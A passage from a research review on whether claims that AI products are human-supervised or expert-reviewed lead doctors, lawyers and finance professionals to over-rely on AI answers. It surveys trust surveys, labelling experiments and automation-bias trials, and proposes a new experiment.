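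Low trust is common in other surveys too. The recruitment firm Paragon Legal surveyed more than 250 legal professionals, and according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds*, one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work and 42% had little or none. Two-thirds had overridden or corrected it, but that figure would include a lawyer who corrected one memo and filed the next 50 unread. Lawyers can also be confident using the tools without being confident in their answers. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), 90% of lawyers felt confident using AI, yet 39% named inaccurate or fabricated outputs as their biggest concern.

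These surveys cover attitudes much better than checking, and the mid-2026 LexisNexis report has no figure for how often lawyers check an answer before using it. In ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*, 76% of attorneys expected law graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated material. In the UK, 69% of the legal professionals in LexisNexis' *AI literacy is the new standard. Are you meeting it?* worried that new lawyers lack such skills. If that worry is justified, a partner who leaves the checking to a new associate is taking a considerable risk.

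The best evidence of what legal users do comes from students. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained students to verify AI output and then let them use AI in an assignment on autonomous vehicles. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let him study their work. He reports in the legal magazine LSJ that completely invented sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for something it didn't support. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars from urban areas, but the source described shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

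Alimardani suggests that *verification drift* may explain such errors. Users start out cautious because they know AI makes things up, but after reading many polished answers, they become more confident in it and feel less need to verify. This would matter for the wording view, because trust could grow without a supervision claim. A survey of new users would also overstate how much they will check a few months later.

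But the study doesn't show that students became less cautious as they worked, because Alimardani examined finished assignments and didn't measure caution at the start and end. Some students may never have checked, and others may have confirmed that a source existed without reading it closely. Checking was hard even for Alimardani, who missed several errors at first and found them only after spending hours on each assignment. A direct test would record how often the same users open the sources for their first answer, their tenth and their hundredth.

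Experience with AI may lead people to check less. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues had checked results at first but became more trusting after using AI for a while. But experience that includes errors can have the opposite effect. In the Romanian hospital, users who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for other users. Whether trust grows over time may therefore depend on how often users find out that an answer was wrong.

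### Finance professionals

We found no comparable survey of trust and checking among accountants, financial analysts or advisers. The closest evidence comes from related occupations. Kelley and colleagues cite a study in which data analysts typically validated AI output by examining the procedure and the data, and a survey in which knowledge workers said that lack of time limited their critical thinking. A financial analyst can similarly recalculate a currency conversion, but an adviser has no such simple test of whether a pension product suits a client, so the two may not check equally well.

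### What supervision claims mean to professionals

No survey found so far covers what professionals take "trained with human feedback", "human-supervised" or "expert-reviewed" to mean. The closest studies measure whether people find human involvement appealing. Kelley and colleagues showed members of the public a passage saying that AI relies on human oversight, testing and feedback to reduce harm, and had them highlight the words they liked or disliked. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* reports that several participants in workshops with patients and clinicians found human oversight reassuring. Someone who likes the sound of oversight may be imagining a regulator, a reviewer at the company or their own doctor.

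Three questions, asked after professionals have seen a supervision claim and an answer, would help to separate these readings. Researchers could begin with an open one:

*How do you think this answer was produced, and what part did people play in it?*

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly asked participants how they thought ChatGPT generates responses. The open question should come first because a list of options that includes a reviewer could suggest the idea to respondents. If many doctors mention a reviewer unprompted, that would be good evidence that they infer one exists.

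The next question would test for per-answer review directly:

*Had anyone read this particular answer before it appeared on your screen?*

A second group should see the same answer without the supervision claim. If 40% of doctors say yes after reading the claim and 30% say yes without it, the claim accounts for ten percentage points. The other 30 must have another cause, perhaps the belief that answers are stored in a database.

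The last question would find out whom professionals have in mind:

*Who are the people this phrase refers to, and when do they do their work?*

Respondents could choose any of the six kinds of involvement, from raters who judged samples during training to the professional using the product. Two lawyers might both say that nobody had read the answer, but one might think the vendor's staff will review it later and correct any mistakes, while the other knows that lawyers must check it themselves. The first has more reason to file the answer without reading it. Researchers should ask about each phrase separately, because "expert-reviewed" suggests much more strongly than "trained with human feedback" that someone reviews each answer.

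## Whether a human-supervision label makes people rely more

Researchers have tested supervision claims by showing people the same advice under different labels, in investment research, personal loans, medical questions and job applications. The results conflict. In some experiments, people relied more on AI advice when they believed a person had overseen it. In others, the claim of oversight made no difference or lowered trust. No participants saw the phrase "trained with human feedback", and the researchers measured what people thought of the advice or whether they followed it, rather than whether they checked it.

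### Investment research from four sources

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), published in *Psychology and Marketing*, reports two experiments with AI-generated investment research. In the first, everyone read the same report, but the researchers attributed it to one of four sources: a human, a "black-box" AI that doesn't reveal its reasoning, a "glass-box" AI that does, or a human-supervised AI. The labels had only small effects on how credible people found the report and no effect on how they invested. People found the report least credible when it was attributed to the human-supervised AI.

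That result counts against the wording view, because "human-supervised AI" is very close to what vendors write. But the second experiment gives the view some support. The researchers split the idea of a human in the loop into five signals that might make a source credible, and tested which of them best explained the link between source and credibility. The best explanation was clearly the inference that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it", which is almost exactly the belief that each answer has been reviewed.

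Both results can be true, because a label works through a belief only if it produces that belief. The arithmetic of such an analysis is:

effect of label on credibility = a × b + c

Here a is how much the label changes people's belief that someone competent reviewed the work, b is how much credibility rises with that belief, and c is everything else the label does. The second experiment suggests that b is large. But if the words "human-supervised" barely change the belief, a is close to zero and the label adds almost no credibility through it. Suppose credibility rises by 0.6 points for each point of belief in a competent review. If readers rate that belief at 5 out of 7 for a human's report and 4 for a supervised AI's, the difference in belief makes the AI's report 0.6 points less credible than the human's.

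The reason the supervised AI did worse than an unsupervised one is less obvious. The word "supervised" may have suggested that the AI couldn't be left to work alone, or readers may have pictured a supervisor who signed off reports without reading them. Either would make sense, since the label doesn't show whether the supervisor was competent or had read the report.

The second experiment also leaves some doubt about whether believing that a competent person reviewed a report makes readers find it more credible. Analyses of this kind generally rely on correlations between people's answers, and readers who are already impressed by a report may conclude that a competent person must have reviewed it. A firmer test would be to tell half the readers that a qualified analyst had checked every figure, and see whether they found the report more credible than the other half did.

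### Customers of a savings bank

Yang and colleagues found a clear effect on behaviour in their German field experiment. They trained a neural network to predict which personal loans would default, and had 27 of the bank's staff assess loans with its help. The bankers made the final recommendations, about 70% of which matched the AI's.

In autumn 2021, research assistants approached customers at two branches and gave each of them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers made a first decision, received advice and then decided again. At least one in ten would be paid according to one of these decisions, so they had a reason to decide carefully. Of the 130 people in the analysis, 45 received advice from the AI, 42 received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and 43 received the same joint advice but with the researchers attributing it to the banker alone.

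The AI and the banker gave identical advice on four of the ten loans, which allows a fair comparison of the labels. Customers' final decisions on those loans matched the advice 79.2% of the time when it came from the banker and the AI, and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. After adjusting for customers' first decisions, their age and other differences, the researchers estimated the gap at 15.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. The gap was 21 points for riskier loans and nine points for safer ones, though the gap for safer loans could have been due to chance.

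The paper also reports that customers did 44.92% better financially with the banker involved. This figure comes from the logarithm of each payoff, which counts a total loss very heavily, so it can be much larger than the percentage gain in euros. Avoiding a total loss in about eight more of every 100 decisions would be enough to produce it, but would add only about €8 to an average payoff of about €111.

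The gain also depended on the advice being good. On all four loans where the advice was identical, it was right to favour two borrowers, who repaid, and to reject two, who defaulted. Customers who followed it more closely were bound to do better. Because the comparison contains no wrong advice, it can't show whether they would have followed the banker's advice to make a bad loan just as readily, though Yang and colleagues warn that they might.

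Customers followed the joint advice about as often as the same advice attributed to the banker alone, so they don't seem to have thought that a banker and an AI made an especially accurate team. To explore why the banker's involvement mattered, the researchers ran an online experiment, with 87 German speakers in the analysis. Everyone saw the same advice, and the researchers described both sources as right about 70% of the time. Participants' decisions matched the advice in 71% of cases with the banker involved and 65% without. After adjustment, the difference was seven points.

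These participants expected a banker to be right less than 70% of the time, so a high opinion of bankers' accuracy can't explain the result. The researchers found that emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, explained it better. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, emotional trust accounted for about a four-percentage-point increase in following the advice. It had no clear effect among those who were more certain.

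People may still have relied more on the advice because they believed it was better. Answers to the three questions about reasoned trust in the adviser were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped one question, and a poor measure can easily miss a real effect. Customers in the field experiment also read much more than a short label. They were told that the bank manager always made the final recommendation and had no financial incentive to mislead them, while the description of the AI included no similar promise about incentives. Some customers may have responded to that promise as well as to the manager's involvement, although the online experiment used more similar descriptions and still found an effect.

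### Medical advice

Patients and the public seem harder to reassure about medical AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same four answers to patients' questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They attributed the answers to a physician, an AI or a physician working with an AI. The last label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them.

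In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated joint advice from a physician and an AI as slightly less reliable than advice from a physician alone, by 0.29 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the physician label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. Advice from the AI alone scored almost exactly the same as the joint advice, so mentioning a physician did not make the AI's advice seem more reliable.

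The second study, with a representative UK sample of 1,230 people, found the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow advice from either source that involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The joint label was very explicit about supervision, describing a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented.

But when participants could save a link to the platform, the label made no clear difference. The link was saved by 22.9% of those who had read the joint advice, 19.3% of those who had read the physician's and 18.5% of those who had read the AI's. The lower ratings did not make people avoid the tool, but saving a link takes one click and no commitment, so this is weak evidence about whether people would act on the advice.

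Saying outright that an answer came from a doctor does seem to make people trust it more. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with 300 members of the public in total. They used questions from an online health platform, with answers written by either doctors or a language model. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them. Experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

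This effect may have little to do with supervision claims, because a label that credits a doctor hides the AI's involvement. In the same research, participants who didn't know the source rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow them even when the advice could be harmful. In a separate test, they identified the source correctly about half the time, no better than guessing.

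*Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, a more recent online experiment, compared advice from an AI skin cancer app with and without a dermatologist supervising remotely. Here supervision did increase trust, which in turn strengthened people's intention to follow the advice. The effect was strongest when the app reported a high risk and when users were already worried. The claim of supervision may have been more reassuring than the one in the experiments by Reis and colleagues because it is easy to see what a dermatologist contributes. But the experiment measured intentions, and people who intend to see a doctor may not make an appointment.

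### A colleague who has verified the advice

Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, tested the effect of explicitly claiming that each answer is reviewed, using an imagined work task. Their 181 participants, aged about 30 on average, played a team leader filling a vacancy. They rated how well each of three applicants fitted the job, saw a recommendation from what they thought was an AI, and rated the applicant again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance and gave every group the same ones.

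The outcome was the *weight of advice*, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (recommended rating − first rating)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Participants who knew only that the recommendation came from an AI gave it an average weight of 0.06. Those who read that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations gave the advice a weight of 0.33. If a participant first rated an applicant at 60 and the AI recommended 80, these weights would produce final ratings of about 61 and 67.

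The difference of 0.27 only just passed the test, which the researchers had made strict because they were making several comparisons. With about 45 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47. Participants gave a weight of 0.25 to a recommendation from a colleague who had used the AI, and 0.30 to one from an AI whose priorities they had set themselves. Both weights were higher than the plain AI's, but not by enough to rule out chance.

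The result can't be called over-reliance, because it is sensible to give more weight to advice that an experienced colleague has verified, and the scenario had no right answer. But it does show why misreading vendors' claims would matter. A professional who takes "expert-trained" to mean that a colleague has verified the answer may give it the extra weight that real verification would deserve.

### Letting users mark the answers themselves

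Human feedback can also come from the professionals who use a product. In *Adjusting Doctor's Reliance on AI Through Labeling for Training Data*, Miyake, Ozaki and colleagues tested whether giving such feedback makes people more willing to use AI. The participants were 25 radiologists and radiographers at a Japanese university hospital. This is one of the few experiments in which professionals did a task from their own field. They had to outline the diaphragm on 40 chest X-rays, and for each image they could draw the lines themselves or choose the AI.

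In the first ten trials, participants who chose the AI handed over the task without seeing the result. In the other 30, which came in random order, they saw the AI's lines and could mark them right or wrong, correct them, or mark them and then correct any they had marked wrong. Participants chose the AI significantly more often when they could mark its output. They also did so when they could correct it, by about 32 percentage points (calculated from the paper's statistics). Adding correction to marking made little further difference.

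The experiment can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of seeing the AI's output, because participants saw the AI's lines in all the later trials and in none of the first ten. A radiologist who won't delegate an X-ray unseen but is willing to inspect lines that a machine has drawn is being careful. The trials without visible lines also always came first, so some participants may have become more comfortable with the AI as they went along.

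The study therefore measured "reliance" as use of the AI. Someone who chose the AI, checked its lines closely and marked them wrong still counted as relying on it. The researchers put a deliberate error into four of the 40 outputs, one for each arrangement. The number of these errors that participants caught would have been a much better measure of over-reliance, but the published results cover only how often participants chose the AI.

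Before they began, all the participants learned that the AI had been trained on data from a radiologist with over 20 years of experience. That is a supervision claim of the kind vendors make, but since everyone received it, the experiment can't show what it did. (The radiologist had in fact drawn all the lines, and there was no AI.)

Still, the result raises the possibility that professionals who have corrected a product many times may feel they have helped train it, and trust it more as a result. The added trust would be reasonable if the vendor used their corrections to improve the product, but not if the product stayed the same.

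### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what the supervised AI is compared with. It can seem better than an AI alone and worse than a person alone, so an experiment that makes only one of these comparisons gives an incomplete picture. Nahar and colleagues' experiment on news comments included all three labels and also measured trust. On average, people trusted a commenter labelled "AI with human assistance" only slightly more than one labelled as an AI (3.06 versus 2.93), and much less than one labelled as human (3.69).

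| Experiment | What it measured | Supervised AI compared with AI alone | Supervised AI compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (field experiment) | Decisions that matched the advice | 15.5 points higher | No clear difference |
| Zysk and colleagues (verified by a colleague) | Weight of advice | 0.27 higher | Not tested |
| Nahar and colleagues | Trust in the commenter | 0.13 higher, possibly by chance | 0.63 lower |
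| Reis and colleagues (first study) | Rated reliability | No difference | 0.29 standard deviations lower |
| *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (first experiment) | Credibility | Lower | Lower |

The results in the last column are more consistent than those in the column before it. Other research also suggests that people trust professionals less for using AI. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) gave US investors analysts' forecast of stock market returns. The investors adjusted their own expectations less when the analysts had used AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the description didn't mention AI and 3.62 when the physician used AI for diagnosis.

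The comparison with AI alone matters more for the question of over-trust, though, because a lawyer deciding whether to check an AI answer already knows it came from an AI. A supervision claim can only add that a person was involved. Experiments that make this comparison still disagree, so differences in the comparison group can't fully explain the conflicting results.

The stakes may explain some of the remaining differences. The banker's involvement mattered most for risky loans, and the dermatologist's when the app reported a high risk. People may want a person involved when they are worried, and care less when rating advice for an imaginary patient, as in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. But high stakes don't guarantee an effect, since the readers of the investment report also faced a financial decision and no label changed what they did.

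The job the person does may matter too. According to In-Mind's article on human oversight, people tend to assume that humans are better at tasks involving personal contact or subjective judgement. That description fits a banker advising customers at their own branch, or a colleague assessing job applicants, better than it fits an unnamed supervisor of an investment report. The most successful labels also specified who had done what. The banker had made the final recommendation, and the colleague had verified the AI's. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a human-AI combination much more after being assured that humans would keep the final decision. But their own joint label was also fairly specific, and it did no better than the AI alone.

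Finally, some of these experiments measured trust and others measured reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinize chatbot answers, defines trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about how to act. One can change without the other. The investment labels slightly changed how credible people found the report, but not how they invested. Similarly, a doctor might rate an AI product poorly in a survey but still accept its answer at the end of a long shift because checking it would take ten minutes.

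When researchers measure choices, the content of the advice often matters more than its label. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. A human adviser with an incentive to promote a fund was significantly less effective.

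*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of health advice. In an experiment, 1,502 US adults rated advice from a human nurse as more credible than advice from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. But agreement with common sense affected ratings about as much as the source did, and sometimes more. People found intuitive advice more credible than accurate advice that went against their expectations, especially when the risk was high. This fits the other-causes view, because a wrong answer that sounds right has an advantage under any label.

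The evidence against the wording view is therefore stronger for vague claims than for specific ones. In two experiments that measured behaviour, people followed AI advice more when they learned that a particular person had decided on it or verified it. The label "human-supervised AI" did not have this effect. A supervision claim may change readers' behaviour only if it makes them think of a competent person reading the answer, and the experiments don't show which of vendors' phrases do that.

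### Why professionals might react differently

Most participants judged advice as customers, patients or members of an online panel. Few were professionals, and none were using a tool they relied on at work. The bankers who helped produce the loan advice came closest to doing so. Their agreement with the AI's recommendations rose from 58.5% to about 70% after they saw its risk assessments, but they had not been told that humans supervised the AI, so such a claim could not have influenced them.

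The effect may be smaller among professionals, who can judge much of an answer themselves. They may also take less comfort from the label than customers took from the banker. A customer can imagine sharing a difficult decision with someone at their own branch, but a doctor who reads "trained with physician feedback" will never meet those physicians and remains responsible for the prescription.

But the effect could also be larger for professionals, because they are used to relying on one another's work. A doctor will often act on a radiologist's report without studying the scan, and a partner may rely on an associate's research. Repeating every check would take too long, so they have to treat a competent colleague's review as a reason not to do their own. A claim that suggests such a review could therefore influence a professional more than a customer, who doesn't have this habit.

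Labels are also harder to miss in an experiment than in ordinary use, where a doctor may have seen the vendor's claim once, on a sales page, months before asking about a patient. Even in experiments, some people can't recall the label correctly. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from their second study, about one in ten recruits, for failing to name the source correctly afterwards. Yang and colleagues excluded ten of their 100 online participants for failing a similar check. Estimates based only on people who remember the label probably exaggerate its effect in daily work.

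### The missing experiment

Suppose researchers want to test whether claims of human supervision make doctors check an AI assistant's answers less. They recruit hospital doctors who already use such an assistant and have each work through several fictional cases in a copy of it, with a realistic time limit. Most of the answers are right, but one says that age alone justifies a lower dose of a blood thinner. The doctors can open the drug reference and the patient's chart, and either would reveal the mistake.

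At the start, the researchers assign each doctor to one of three descriptions of the product:

1. "This assistant uses AI to answer clinical questions."
2. "This assistant uses AI to answer clinical questions. It was trained with feedback from physicians."
3. "This assistant uses AI to answer clinical questions. A physician reviews each answer before you see it."

Doctors who believe the third description have a good reason to check less, so the difference between the first and third groups would show how much a promise of per-answer review changes their behaviour. Suppose 60% of doctors check the wrong answer under the first description and 50% under the third. If 59% check it under the second, they evidently know the difference between training and review. If the second figure is also close to 50%, they are treating a claim about training as a promise of review. Similar figures in all three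 groups would count heavily against the wording view, because even an explicit promise would not have changed what doctors do. Since the third description would be untrue, the researchers should tell the doctors from the outset that the product is a simulation and explain the deception afterwards.

The main outcome should be whether a doctor opens the reference or the chart before deciding on the dose. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that a record of a conversation shows what users say next but reveals little about what they believe or later decide. The software therefore needs to log what happens outside the chat, including how long each page stays open, because someone who closes a source after two seconds has hardly checked it. The researchers should count how many doctors accept the wrong dose and how many reject correct answers. They should save any questions about who reviewed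 the answers for the end, since asking earlier could prompt extra checking.

Such an experiment needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 60% to 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. A common refinement of the formula gives about 390 per group, or 1,170 doctors in total. Testing both claims against the plain description, with a stricter threshold to allow for two comparisons, would take about 470 per group. Detecting a fall of five points, from 60% to 55%, would take about 1,530 per group even at the 5% threshold.

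With 45 people in each group, roughly the number in the hiring experiment, a study measuring this outcome could reliably detect only falls of about 28 points or more. A smaller effect could still matter a lot in a product that answers thousands of clinical questions a day. Recruiting enough doctors would be expensive but feasible, since the American Medical Association's 2026 survey reached enough physicians for this three-group design in about two months.

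## How often doctors, lawyers and finance professionals accept wrong answers

Professionals accept wrong AI answers fairly often even when nobody has told them that a person checked the output. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can knowingly give doctors a wrong answer and see how they respond. The results range from a few extra mistakes to an acceptance rate of 80%, partly because researchers use different tasks and measure different things.

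### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each of the 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

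Three physicians scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had seen the errors. They assessed the diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound recommendations and 76.1% in the group with some flawed ones.

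A planted error probably hurt doctors' performance more than these averages suggest, because half the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the cases with errors was twice the average, or about 28 points on the reasoning score and roughly 29 more wrong first diagnoses per 100 cases. The effect may have been larger still for doctors who read the recommendations, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

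But the two groups may not have done equally well on the cases where the advice was sound. Doctors who noticed one bad recommendation may have dismissed good ones afterwards, which would make part of the gap under-reliance. The trial also compared flawed advice only with good advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. If doctors would have scored 80% on their own, good advice raised their scores by about five points and flawed advice lowered them by about seven, so the errors caused only around half of the gap.

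Every doctor in the trial had taken a course on AI, so nobody knows whether untrained doctors would have done worse, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis. Still, 20 hours of instruction, including a warning that language models make mistakes, did not fully protect these doctors from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that a general warning is not enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since used planted errors with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, but both groups in that trial saw the errors because its purpose was to test a remedy.

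### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI might have made the mistake anyway, because some cases are easy for both to get wrong. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake without seeing the AI's answer.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in consultations that the researchers had randomly assigned to AI support. The hidden suggestions from the other consultations served as a comparison.

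When the AI was wrong and its suggestions were visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of its leading suggestions in 55.8% of cases. When the suggestions were hidden, the figure was 38.8%. The effect of seeing them was therefore:

55.8% − 38.8% = 17.0 percentage points

About 70% of what looked like over-reliance would probably have happened anyway. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so it isn't surprising that the doctors and the AI often made the same mistakes. The study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the 17 points. It found a clearer benefit in the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

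*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue in which agreement with wrong AI answers was even more often coincidental. Pathologists' diagnoses matched a wrong answer from the AI in 93 observations, but in 81 of these their unassisted diagnosis was also wrong. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect with AI assistance. Those 12 made up 0.2% of all observations, but this figure depends on how often the AI was wrong as well as on how often pathologists followed it, so a very accurate tool could produce the same figure even if its users accepted every mistake.

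The 80% acceptance rate for lists of possible diagnoses in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* counts every match between a radiologist and the AI, including mistakes the radiologist would have made alone. The rate also comes from very few cases. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients. Judging by its accuracy in each format, the AI put the wrong diagnosis first for seven patients when it gave a list, five when it gave its standard answer and four when it explained its reasoning step by step. One or two unusually misleading images could explain much of the gap between formats.

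The results for the step-by-step format give another reason to doubt that explanations help people reject wrong answers. Radiologists who saw this format had overall accuracy 12.2 points higher than those who had no AI. But when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they matched the AI 30.4% of the time, almost the same as the 30.6% among those who saw the standard answer. Overall accuracy can evidently improve without people rejecting more of the wrong answers.

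### Radiologists and missed cancers

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

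| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Like the Pakistani trial, this study compared bad advice with good advice. Radiologists working alone might have been right less than 80% of the time, in which case the wrong suggestions did less harm than the table implies.

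The AI was also simulated: the researchers chose the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a newly developed product. This is a good way to study how people respond to advice they think comes from AI. It doesn't measure how often a real product would mislead them, because the researchers set the error rate at 30%, far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

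A more accurate tool gives users fewer wrong answers to accept, but might also make them less careful. If a tool improves from 20 wrong answers in 100 to five, and its users go from accepting 30% of the wrong answers to accepting 60%, the number of accepted errors still falls from six to three, even though the rate of over-reliance has doubled. A high acceptance rate in an experiment with a newer model would therefore not necessarily mean that patients were worse off.

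In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts, which mark suspicious areas. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The AI's error in these cases was a missing mark rather than a false statement. Readers apparently took the missing mark as a sign that nothing was there, or searched less thoroughly. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the test set contained unusually many AI errors.

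A written answer can mislead in the same way. An assistant that correctly states the usual dose of a blood thinner but doesn't mention kidney function has told the doctor nothing false, so checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the problem.

### How many errors a reviewer catches

Readers who are told that humans supervise an AI may imagine that someone checks each answer. Such checking does catch many errors, and it works best when people are looking for mistakes in a text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers put common errors, such as omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior colleagues, some still in training, caught 80.0%. Even the fastest reader needed 25 seconds for each report.

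Reviewers of AI answers may well do worse. A reader can see a contradiction on the page, such as a tumour described as being in the left lung and later in the right. A wrong dose is harder to catch because the text can be consistent, so the reviewer has to know the right dose or look it up.

Review also worked well for notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that reviewing the notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be especially hard to find, according to the paper, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

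Answers to patients' questions are closer to what a doctor would get from an AI assistant. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one group of surgeons wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a GPT-4o draft, and a third told the model what to change.

When surgeons could edit the drafts directly, they left 110 of the 144 unchanged. Judging by the average times, they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft. That was enough time to read a draft of about 60 words, but not to look much up. Experienced surgeons may not have needed to, because the questions were routine.

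The surgeons caught some serious errors. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, and a surgeon corrected it. Another surgeon objected to telling patients to fast for six hours before the operation when two would be enough. But surgeons also let through advice they wouldn't have given. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it because it was "not completely wrong".

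That isn't clear evidence of automation bias, because surgeons differ over such advice and a hospital may prefer one standard answer. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, also rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones and five of those revised through instructions. The answers written from scratch averaged about 90 characters and left a lot out. A reviewer who changes very little can therefore still send patients better answers than they would have written alone.

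Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI program to look for errors in 1,570 AI-written drafts for clinicians at Stanford. The program found an average of 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft they discarded. Clinicians seem to have avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

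The researchers also found that subtle clinical errors made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts clinicians used. For example, the share of errors in which the draft failed to direct the patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points higher. This would fit with reviewers noticing obvious faults and missing omissions, but the evidence is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so 1.1 percentage points is less than one error. Clinicians may also have corrected the errors before they sent the messages. The program was also unreliable at identifying errors. In 100 drafts that a physician also labelled, it found 59 of the physician's 102 errors and raised 75 flags that the physician had not.

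In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the AI-written notes. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

The number of errors left after a review is:

errors in the AI's answers × share the reviewer misses

In an invented example, suppose an assistant gets eight answers in 100 wrong and a doctor catches 80% of the errors, so 1.6 get through. The vendor then adds its own reviewer, who doesn't know the patient and catches only 40%. If the doctor stays just as careful, about one error gets through (8 × 0.6 × 0.2). But if the doctor relaxes because someone has already looked, and catches only 50% of the remaining errors, 2.4 get through (8 × 0.6 × 0.5), which is more than with no vendor reviewer. So even a true claim that every answer is reviewed could lead doctors to accept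 more wrong answers.

### Law students and legal AI

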